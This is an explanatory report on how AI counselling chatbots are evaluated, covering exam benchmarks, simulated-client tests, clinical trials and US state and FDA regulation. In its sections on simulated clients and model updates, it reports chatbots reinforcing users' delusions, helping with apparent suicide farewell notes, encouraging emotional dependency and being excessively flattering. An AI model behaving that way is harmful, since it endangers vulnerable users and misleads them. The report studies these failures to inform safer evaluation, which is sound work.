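The exam questions didn't reveal the problem because they describe delusions from an observer's point of view. In the CounselingBench case about "the shadow man", the model is given the information that the client has schizophrenia, so it can identify his belief as a symptom. A user with the same belief would present it as a fact and ask for advice on keeping his food safe. He might also be friendly, persistent and hurt by any doubt, and exam questions don't test how a model responds to that pressure.

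Newer models would almost certainly pass a licensing exam too, so a pass can't distinguish a model that reinforces delusions 2% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Good performance with other simulated clients isn't a reliable sign that a model will avoid reinforcing delusions either. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in MindEval, whose clients are depressed or anxious, but Transluce names Gemini 2.5 among the older models that most often went along with delusions.

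### When distress is hidden in a request

Most of the cases that are still difficult for recent models involve requests for practical help. Transluce found that these models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves. In a few cases they helped with farewell notes to loved ones. The man who asks about the tax on giving away his car presents the same difficulty.

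It isn't obvious how a model should respond here, because novelists write about suicide and people with terminal illnesses write farewell letters. A model that treated every such request as an emergency would be useless to them and might discourage them from asking for help later. Transluce calls the creative writing a grey area and classes half of its 14 behaviours as exploratory, because their effect on people in crisis isn't well understood. A human counsellor would usually ask a question before deciding how to respond, and a model could do the same.

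Transluce tested the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had already removed them from their apps. Those apps may have had extra safeguards. For the models it could test both ways, Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

### Where simulated clients fall short

Simulated clients are often easier to help than real ones. To check how realistic MindEval's clients were, Pombal and colleagues hired ten psychologists to play the same kinds of clients and compared 432 of their messages with a model's. Giving the model the full instructions brought its messages closer to the psychologists' than any shorter version did, but the psychologists still gave more of the short, guarded answers that people use to refuse a suggestion or change the subject. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated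 clients share more and accept advice more readily than real patients would. The psychologists were also only playing patients, and may be more articulate than real ones.

The realism of simulated clients matters most for testing vague disclosure, which requires a client who holds something back. In the VERA-MH study, researchers told simulated users how much to reveal about their suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of how much they revealed matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. The clinicians found the users' situations mostly realistic but their communication only somewhat realistic, mainly because they repeated themselves. Belli and colleagues add that therapists may not be the best judges of realism, since people are usually more direct with a chatbot than in therapy.

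Model judges make mistakes too. Depending on the model, VERA-MH's judges missed 15% to 23% of the cases that most clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. In MindEval, three judge models from different companies agreed with each other more than with the psychologists, so adding more judges wouldn't necessarily correct their errors. Developers can also train their models on the published client profiles.

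Most of these conversations are short compared with how some people use chatbots. DistressBench includes a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained people tried to make one small Gemini model fail. They recorded at least one violation, such as encouraging emotional dependency or reinforcing psychosis, in 18 of the 20. This is weak evidence of how often failures normally occur, because the testers were trying to cause them, but a test of three scripted messages would have missed many of these violations. None of the tests follows a client over weeks of sessions, as most human therapy does.

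A simulated client also can't recover or come to harm. Researchers can use one to test a model in situations too dangerous for a volunteer and see whether the model asked about suicide or went along with a delusion, but not whether asking made anyone safer. If the simulated man with the car says at the end that he feels better, that is because the model simulating him predicted that such a man would say so.

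## Trials and studies with real users

Real people leave things out, misread answers and ignore good advice, and they can get better or worse. Studies of people who use a chatbot in their own lives for weeks provide evidence at the "does" level of Miller's pyramid. In other studies, volunteers act out a scenario or come to a university for one session, which is closer to "shows how".

### Medical knowledge in the hands of the public

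The most direct test of whether exam knowledge helps users comes from general medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers marked these answers against lists of relevant conditions from four other doctors.

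The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

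The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message was incomplete in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

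The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Unlike exam candidates, users had to decide which symptoms to report and which suggestions to believe. Counselling clients are in the same position. For example, the man who wants to give away his car may not think his wife's death is relevant to a tax question.

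### Whether exam questions or simulated users predicted the results

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, and in every scenario, each model did better on the questions than its users did at naming a relevant condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they were little help in predicting which scenarios users would get wrong. However, each model had only ten scenarios, typically with a couple of dozen questions each, so the study could have missed a modest correlation.

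The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, who did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. On scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, real people scored only two or three points higher on choosing the right action and no higher on naming conditions.

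These results are a reason to be cautious about tests with simulated clients, including those for counselling. But Bean and colleagues gave their simulated patients only a scenario and a task, while a lot of effort went into making the clients in MindEval and VERA-MH write like people. Nobody has checked whether this makes the scores better at predicting how real clients fare.

The study has other limits. The participants weren't ill, received £2.25 each and had no reason to be frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a more realistic test. In it, 100 patients at a primary care clinic described their problems by text to AMIE, Google's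 diagnostic chatbot, while human supervisors monitored safety. The study can show whether a chatbot is workable in a clinic, but 100 patients are too few to reveal uncommon mistakes.

### Therapy sessions scored like a human therapist's

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues studied a task much closer to counselling. They gave 65 university students one 30-minute session each with a chatbot that used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. The students had real but fairly mild problems, such as perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations. A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to analysing the problem, trying a technique and closing the session.

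Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to assess human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with an average of 40.3 for human therapists, which the researchers took from earlier studies. Since the human average is so close to the threshold, many human sessions probably fell short of it too.

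How the chatbot compares with therapists depends on which studies of therapists the comparison includes. Across all 17, the chatbot was about 0.3 standard deviations worse. It was half a standard deviation better than the therapists in five medium-quality studies and not significantly different from those in the six best, though that doesn't prove it was as good. The overall deficit must therefore come mostly from the remaining six studies.

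The chatbot scored higher than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration. It did worse on techniques specific to CBT, and had trouble identifying the beliefs behind a student's problem, helping students reach their own insights and adapting its methods to the individual. The leading models on CounselingBench showed nearly the opposite pattern, doing worst on core counselling attributes. That result came from different models and very few questions, but the contrast fits the difference between the tasks, because in a session it is easier to produce a warm sentence than to choose a technique that suits someone whose problem is not yet clear.

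The raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, which may have influenced them. They also applied the scale to text, although its designers had meant it for recordings. Herbener told Dolan that skill in a session is not the same as effectiveness, and that future assessments may have to account for models' tendency to agree with users too much. A chatbot that validates everything a student says could score well for warmth without challenging the belief that keeps the student anxious.

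The company Limbic published *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* in Nature Medicine. In the study, 227 people had live sessions with a general model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), one of those models plus Limbic's clinical reasoning software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts in a blinded review.

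The models with Limbic's software scored 43% higher on average than the models alone, according to the company's press release in City AM, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. An exam score for GPT-4 or Claude would not have revealed this difference, because the underlying model was the same. The release also says that, in clinicians' ratings of the transcripts, 74.3% of the sessions with the software beat the top 10% of human sessions. However, the users' own scores for the AI and the human therapists were statistically indistinguishable.

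Limbic sells the software, so it has an interest in the result. According to its press release, 51.7% of the heaviest users recovered, compared with 32.8% of those who used it less. That comparison is weaker evidence than the blinded ratings, because people who are already improving may be more willing to keep using the software.

### Therabot and the waiting list

Randomised treatment trials measure changes in people's symptoms. Because researchers choose at random who gets the chatbot, the groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference between them is evidence that access to the chatbot caused it.

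Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, which they had built. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), it enrolled 210 people with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 had unlimited access to the app for four weeks and 104 had none. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that in the Therabot group, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Users said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional.

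The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups, not the 51%, because many people seek help when they feel at their worst and then improve somewhat without treatment. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that this difference was significant for all three kinds of symptom.

But the Therabot trial's control group was on a waiting list, which makes almost any treatment look good. People who know they will get help later may put off seeking it elsewhere, and they miss the encouragement of starting treatment. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of attention and hope. The researchers want future trials to include an active control and a comparison with a similar amount of in-person therapy, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of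 a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*.

Jacobson, one of Therabot's creators, personally monitored all the messages during the trial, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. The results may therefore not hold for an unsupervised chatbot. As of August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

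### Trials against another treatment

A larger trial in Israel compared a chatbot called Kai with both group therapy and a waiting list. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) report results for 977 distressed university students in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*. The same team's *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* gives very similar results for 995 students and appears to describe the same trial.

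Students in the Kai group could message Kai at any time for 12 weeks, and used it for about 82 minutes a week on average. The therapy groups met weekly for 90 minutes with a psychologist. The table below shows how anxiety scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 21. The last two columns show how many of the students who started above the study's cut-off for anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had dropped below it after 12 weeks.

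| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Below anxiety cut-off | Below PTSD cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 56.5% | 58.3% |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 10.4% | 53.2% |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.3% | 54.3% |

Kai's users ended up about two points better off than students on the waiting list, but more than half of that difference came from the waiting-list students getting worse. The 12 weeks probably included the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, which may be why their anxiety rose. If so, Kai may have protected its users during a frightening time, which would be useful but is not the same as treating an anxiety disorder.

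Group therapy is a weak comparison here because it had no measurable effect on anxiety. The groups had about 20 members each, which left little time for any one student. On depression, Kai did better than the waiting list but not clearly better than group therapy. In the PTSD column, 58% of the students with high scores improved with Kai, but 54% of those on the waiting list improved as much with no treatment. Without a control group, Kai would appear to have helped all of the 58%.

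Students reported all the outcomes themselves in questionnaires, and they knew which treatment they had received. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. An independent assistant handled the randomisation, which prevents bias in assigning students to treatments but not other kinds of bias. The investigators suggest using such systems alongside other care or as an early intervention, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

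*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT in a trial of 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 of them had sessions with ChatMind, an app built around solution-focused therapy, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither.

Compared with the third group, depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression, and their results did not differ significantly from each other. The ChatGPT result (p = 0.02) would not remain significant after a strict correction for four outcomes. The trial was far too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. More people completed all nine sessions with ChatGPT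 (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), although ChatMind's parent company helped recruit participants through another of its apps.

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, randomly assigned 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to Limbic's app or to an active control, digital CBT workbooks. Participants used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbooks and for 3.8 times as long, but after six weeks the app had been no more effective.

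In the Kai trial, students who sent more messages improved more, and Shoshani and colleagues treat engagement as a likely cause. But students chose how much to write, and some may have kept writing because Kai was helping them. The workbook trial assigned treatments at random, and people given the more engaging treatment did not improve more than the others.

### What the trials say about exam scores

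In all these trials, the researchers judged the chatbots by users' symptoms, and none used a licensing exam to decide whether a chatbot was ready. Kuta's trial has the closest link to the exam benchmarks because most of its ChatGPT conversations used GPT-4o, which scored 94% on PsychCounsel-Bench. People who talked to ChatGPT became somewhat less depressed than people who did nothing, but the improvement could have come from GPT-4o's knowledge of counselling, the relief of writing about a problem, or the expectation of help.

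To find out whether exam scores predict outcomes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models with different scores. Such a trial would need about 16/*d*² people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups. If outcomes differed by 0.2 standard deviations between a high-scoring and a low-scoring model, that would be 400 people per model. None of the chatbot trials described here had that many people in any group.

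### Harms that short trials miss

Even a trial that is large enough to measure average benefit can be much too small to detect a rare disaster. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a proportion *p* of its users. The chance that a trial with *n* users sees no case at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives an upper limit for the true rate:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Kuta reported no adverse events in a trial that assigned 104 participants to a chatbot. The true rate could still be as high as 3/104, or 2.9%, which would be 29,000 people for every million users. A trial would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000. It would need many more to show that the harm was more common with the chatbot than without it.

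The trials also left out many of the people most at risk. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were acutely suicidal or psychotic, and Herbener and colleagues excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. These exclusions protected the participants, but they also mean that the trials provide little evidence about the crises that other researchers study with simulated clients.

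Supervision reduces harm within a trial too. In the Kai trial, software flagged messages that suggested acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them and could contact the student. If nobody comes to harm in such a trial, the clinicians may be part of the reason. A company that removes them would be offering a different treatment from the one in the trial.

Dependence is also hard to detect because it can look like success at first. The loneliest students in the Kai trial spent about 124 minutes a week with the chatbot, against 61 for the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. After the trial, 76% of Kai's users wanted to continue. They may have found it helpful, or some may have begun to use it in place of friends. The outcome questionnaires covered symptoms, well-being and life satisfaction, so they couldn't distinguish these possibilities.

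Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge the risk, citing studies suggesting that strong attachment to a chatbot may worsen loneliness or weaken the motivation to see people. They designed Kai to encourage contact with others. Testing whether this works would require following users for much longer than 12 weeks and asking how much time they spend with other people. The trial's three-month follow-up reached only 64% of the students, and the others may have been doing better or worse than those it reached.

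### Evidence from everyday use

Companies can observe far more users than researchers can enrol in a trial. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

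These figures show how many people bring serious problems to a general chatbot, but they aren't rates of harm. Someone may have been suicidal long before opening ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped. The estimates also depend on how OpenAI defined and detected the signs. The same person can appear in several weeks, so adding up the weekly figures would not give the number of people affected in a year.

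There is plenty of evidence that harm can occur. A review published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026 covered 119 papers and identified 22 types of harm. Developers can use a review like this to learn what to look for, and a single well-documented case can reveal a danger that no trial has picked up. But the number of papers on a harm reflects how much attention researchers and journalists have paid to it, so a type of harm that appears in 20 papers may affect fewer people than one that appears in two.

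Nobody has reliable rates for these harms. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many people used a chatbot for emotional support, how many of them came to harm, and how many similar people came to harm without using one. News reports and lawsuits describe some of the cases but don't show the total number of users. Companies have the conversations but usually don't learn what happened to the user afterwards. Hospitals and coroners may know what happened but often have no record of the conversation.

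## What laws and regulators accept as proof of fitness

No US state law on AI therapy lets a language model earn a counselling licence, however well it does in exams, simulated sessions or trials. Most reserve therapy for licensed people or forbid companies to claim that AI can replace licensed people. Utah comes closest to accepting test results, because a company can use its own safety testing as part of a legal defence. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a product to treat a particular condition, which is different from licensing a practitioner.

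### Four states that acted in 2025

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows a person or company to offer therapy only if a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines a licensed professional as an individual with a valid state licence, which excludes software. It makes no exception for AI that has proved safe or effective, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

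The Illinois act also bars therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states", though they may use it for scheduling, billing and notes. The ban on detection apparently stops a therapist from using a model to look for signs of suicidal thinking in a session transcript, even if tests show that it finds signs the therapist missed.

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. That wording may well not cover a general chatbot that people use for therapy. The act also bars companies from stating or implying that their system can provide professional mental health care, with no exception for true claims. A company that advertised that its chatbot had passed the counsellors' licensing exam could therefore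 be fined up to $15,000.

Only one provision of the Nevada act requires evidence about performance. The state's Department of Education must write a policy for school counsellors who use AI, including a way to examine the AI's accuracy and efficacy. Schools may not replace counsellors with AI.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) allows a company to offer a mental health chatbot if it tells users that they are talking to AI, does not sell their health information and follows limits on advertising. The company can still be accused of breaking the state's licensing law, but it has a defence if it has documented how it built the chatbot, filed a written policy with the state and kept to that policy.

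The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how the company responds to emergencies. It must also describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure the chatbot poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. The act doesn't specify a test or sample size, and the company can do the testing itself.

An exam score would be weak support for that defence. A trial could compare the risks directly, but it would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of clients get clearly worse while seeing a human therapist, and that a company wants to show that its chatbot's rate is at most two percentage points higher. If the two rates are really equal, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing this is about:

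*n* = 6.2 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

The 6.2 comes from the 80% chance of success and the 5% risk of wrongly passing a chatbot that is two points worse. The Kai trial, which had 977 students in three groups, was much too small for this purpose. Even a company whose defence succeeded would not have a licence, because the act does not recognise a chatbot as a licensed therapist.

California began by regulating the professional titles that AI can use. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets the state's licensing boards act against developers whose AI uses a term that falsely implies a health care licence. A legislative analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), explains that the state reserves such titles for people who have met requirements that demonstrate competence. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from discussing someone's depression, as long as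 it doesn't pose as a licensed professional.

A stricter Californian bill, SB 903, would have required a licensed professional to conduct any psychotherapy offered. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He thought the restrictions too broad, including a rule that professionals must directly approve routine screening results, according to physician Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). But Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians.

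California has also adopted a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, joining Connecticut and Virginia as the third state to do so, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Another new law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. An auditor could check a company's safety claims, but passing an audit would not license a chatbot to practise.

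### The laws of 2026

Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) says these laws rely largely on states' power to license professionals. One of them, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, lets a therapist use AI to communicate therapeutically with a client only if the therapist, client and AI are all interacting in real time, so reading the transcript afterwards is not enough.

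Colorado's act mostly restricts what companies may claim about their chatbots, although Ruder (2026) includes the state in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. Companies may not present a chatbot as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed professional. They may still offer coaching, journalling and even safety planning, which helps people prepare for a suicidal crisis, if the product doesn't diagnose or treat a disorder and makes clear that it doesn't replace clinical care.

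Colorado's exemption for FDA-authorised products has the same condition. If a company showed in trials that its chatbot treats depression, and the FDA authorised it for that use, the chatbot would not qualify for the exemption. The act does let researchers test AI therapy under an ethics board, and DHInsights describes a research exception in Vermont's law too. Researchers in these states can gather evidence that a chatbot is safe and effective, but the laws provide no way to license a chatbot on that evidence.

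| State | Main rule | What test results could change |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | A licensed professional must provide the therapy | Nothing |
| Nevada | No AI built to give professional care, and no claims that it can | Nothing |
| Tennessee | No claims that AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | Nothing |
| Colorado | A professional must take part in real time, and companies may not claim to offer AI psychotherapy | FDA authorisation exempts only products that don't diagnose or treat |
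| California | No terms that imply a licence, and no independent AI performance of licensed functions | Nothing that would give an AI system a licence |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal if they meet rules on disclosure, privacy and advertising | Testing can support a defence |

*State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app company, reports that Tennessee allows fines of $5,000 and private lawsuits. Idaho has a similar ban on misleading claims, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. The law firm Hooper Lundy says Nebraska prohibits conversational AI from presenting itself as designed for professional mental health care.

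Moen counts 12 other laws, in 11 states, that apply to companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. They require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. These laws regulate what a chatbot does in a conversation, regardless of how it would score on an exam.

### The medical-device route

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression is subject to FDA regulation, but one that offers stress relief can often avoid it by calling its product a wellness app. Developers don't sell general chatbots as treatments, so most mental health conversations with chatbots involve products the FDA hasn't reviewed.

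When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025, the agency had not authorised any such product. It asked the committee to consider an imaginary chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who didn't want to see a therapist. In later versions, people could get the chatbot without a prescription, it could make diagnoses, or children could use it.

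Committee members saw a possible benefit for people who can't get care. The evidence they discussed included trials with a suitable control group, measures of whether patients improve, and follow-up long enough to detect relapse or dependence. They also discussed how a product would connect someone in crisis with a human, and how its maker would monitor it after release. The four-week Therabot trial, which used a waiting-list control, would meet only part of this standard.

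The next month, the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO for digital health products, including some for behavioural health. The agency planned to let selected companies offer products before the usual authorisation while they collected data on patients. This could produce evidence from ordinary care much sooner. But people may use a product before anyone has shown that it works, so the pilot's value depends on how closely companies monitor patients.

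### What the professional bodies want

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory warning people not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps for psychotherapy, because these tools lack the scientific evidence and regulation needed to keep users safe. The association wants randomised trials, and laws to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

The American Counseling Association's working group on AI accepts AI as an aid to counsellors but not as a replacement for them. It recommends against using AI to diagnose mental health conditions and tells clients not to depend on it in a crisis.

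NBCC, which owns the NCE and NCMHCE, does not appear to have commented publicly on models taking its exams. It sets the NCE pass mark on the assumption that candidates have taken counselling coursework, so it has not endorsed a model's pass as evidence of anything.

Professional associations also have a financial interest in keeping therapy for their members. Three groups representing psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored SB 903, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The board, which licenses the state's counsellors, supported the bill on the condition that it was amended. The safety concerns can still be valid despite these interests, and the studies with simulated clients support several of them.

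### What a licence does besides test

A licence makes a named person responsible, and a board can discipline that person and a client can sue them. A model can't be penalised in these ways, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built or deployed it, or on a clinician who used it.

States have not settled how to divide that responsibility. Illinois makes licensed professionals fully responsible for the AI they use, while Colorado leaves a developer's liability for defects to consumer protection law. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that no state had passed any of the year's bills on liability for harm caused by AI tools. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that addressed protection for clinicians who override an AI recommendation, according to Nonalgorithmic. Without such protection, a clinician may be responsible for a system's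 mistakes and still face pressure from an employer to follow its advice.

Counsellors may also have to act when someone is in danger. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens another person can have a duty to take reasonable steps to protect that person. State rules differ, but they also let counsellors break confidentiality in some emergencies. A counsellor worried about the man who is giving away his car could call his daughter or arrange an emergency assessment. A chatbot may not know his name or location, and may have no way to contact anyone.

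Confidentiality is also stronger with a licensed person. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege that generally keeps conversations with a licensed psychotherapist out of federal court. Conversations with a general chatbot have no established privilege of this kind. Colorado now forbids companies from suggesting that users' data has protection comparable to therapist–client confidentiality. California's AB 1979 goes further by bringing health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law.

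A licence also limits what its holder may do and requires continuing education. Utah's defence includes something like a limited scope, because the filed policy must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations. A general-purpose model is harder to restrict this way because it also answers questions about tax and medication. A company can train a model on new material overnight, but the update may also change behaviour that was previously safe.

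### Results for a version that no longer exists

A model can change substantially under the same name, whereas a counsellor changes little in the month after passing the NCE. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it within days. The update could have made GPT-4o worse at responding to deluded users without changing its exam score.

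A company can also change how a model behaves without retraining it, for example by instructing it to keep replies short, giving it a memory of earlier conversations or adding a filter that blocks messages about self-harm. In Limbic's study, the same models got much better ratings with Limbic's clinical software than without it. A certificate would therefore have to cover the whole product, including its instructions, memory and filters.

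Utah's law partly addresses this problem by requiring companies that want to use the defence to document the foundation models they used and keep testing after release. But companies don't have to send the state revisions to a filed policy, and the act doesn't say how large a change has to be before they must test again.

The FDA has a more developed procedure for changes to AI devices. Guidance it completed in December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one and what results are acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This procedure is better suited to a planned improvement in how a chatbot detects a crisis than to a switch to a new model with unfamiliar faults.

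Researchers can't run a 12-week trial for every update, but they can run frequent checks with simulated clients. Suppose one version fails to ask about suicide in 2% of the conversations where it should, and the next fails in 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 16 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.04² = 384 simulated conversations with each version. That is practical before each release, although the test can find only the faults that its simulated clients bring out.

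### Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a 2025 article in JAMA Internal Medicine, Eric Bressman and colleagues argue for licensing clinical AI. They argue that device regulation suits products with a narrow purpose better than AI that could handle many kinds of clinical work. Clinical licensing includes entry requirements, supervised practice, a defined scope of practice and disciplinary procedures. An exam could be one of the requirements, but the AI would also have to show how it performs under supervision.

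The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA authorise it. The bill would not create a licence for counselling.

Utah has already tried staged supervision for a simpler task. In January 2026, it announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could issue more without prior review. If they found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, so later checks would still matter.

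A doctor can approve a prescription renewal before the patient gets it, but counselling is harder to supervise this way because a counsellor who approved every chatbot message would be doing much of the work. A pilot could instead start with low-risk clients, have a counsellor read every conversation the same day, and reduce the review if the results are good. Supervisors often review practicum students' sessions in a similar way, from recordings.

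Supporters of licensing can point to the number of people who have no therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office supporting SB 903. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that bans could deny people a safe and effective treatment. That would be a serious harm, but the existing trials can't yet establish that the treatment is safe.

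People use general chatbots for emotional support whether or not their state allows AI therapy. Illinois can stop a company from selling a carefully tested therapy chatbot while its residents continue to confide in a general one that no regulator has assessed for that purpose. A licence could give companies a reason to submit their products to testing and supervision, and would let users tell which products had been tested and supervised.

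Opponents of AI therapy stress accountability. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social workers' association (NASW-NV), objects to platforms that offer therapy without credentials or oversight. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, argues in a statement from his office that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". A licensing scheme could partly answer this objection by making a company responsible for its model, with insurance to pay people the model harms.

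Revocation would be harder to make work. When a board suspends one counsellor, that counsellor's clients have to find someone else. If it suspended a popular model, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people would lose their support on the same day, some of them in crisis. A regulator might hesitate, and a company that knew this would have less to fear from breaking the rules. But leaving a faulty model in service could be worse, because it might repeat the same mistake with every user.

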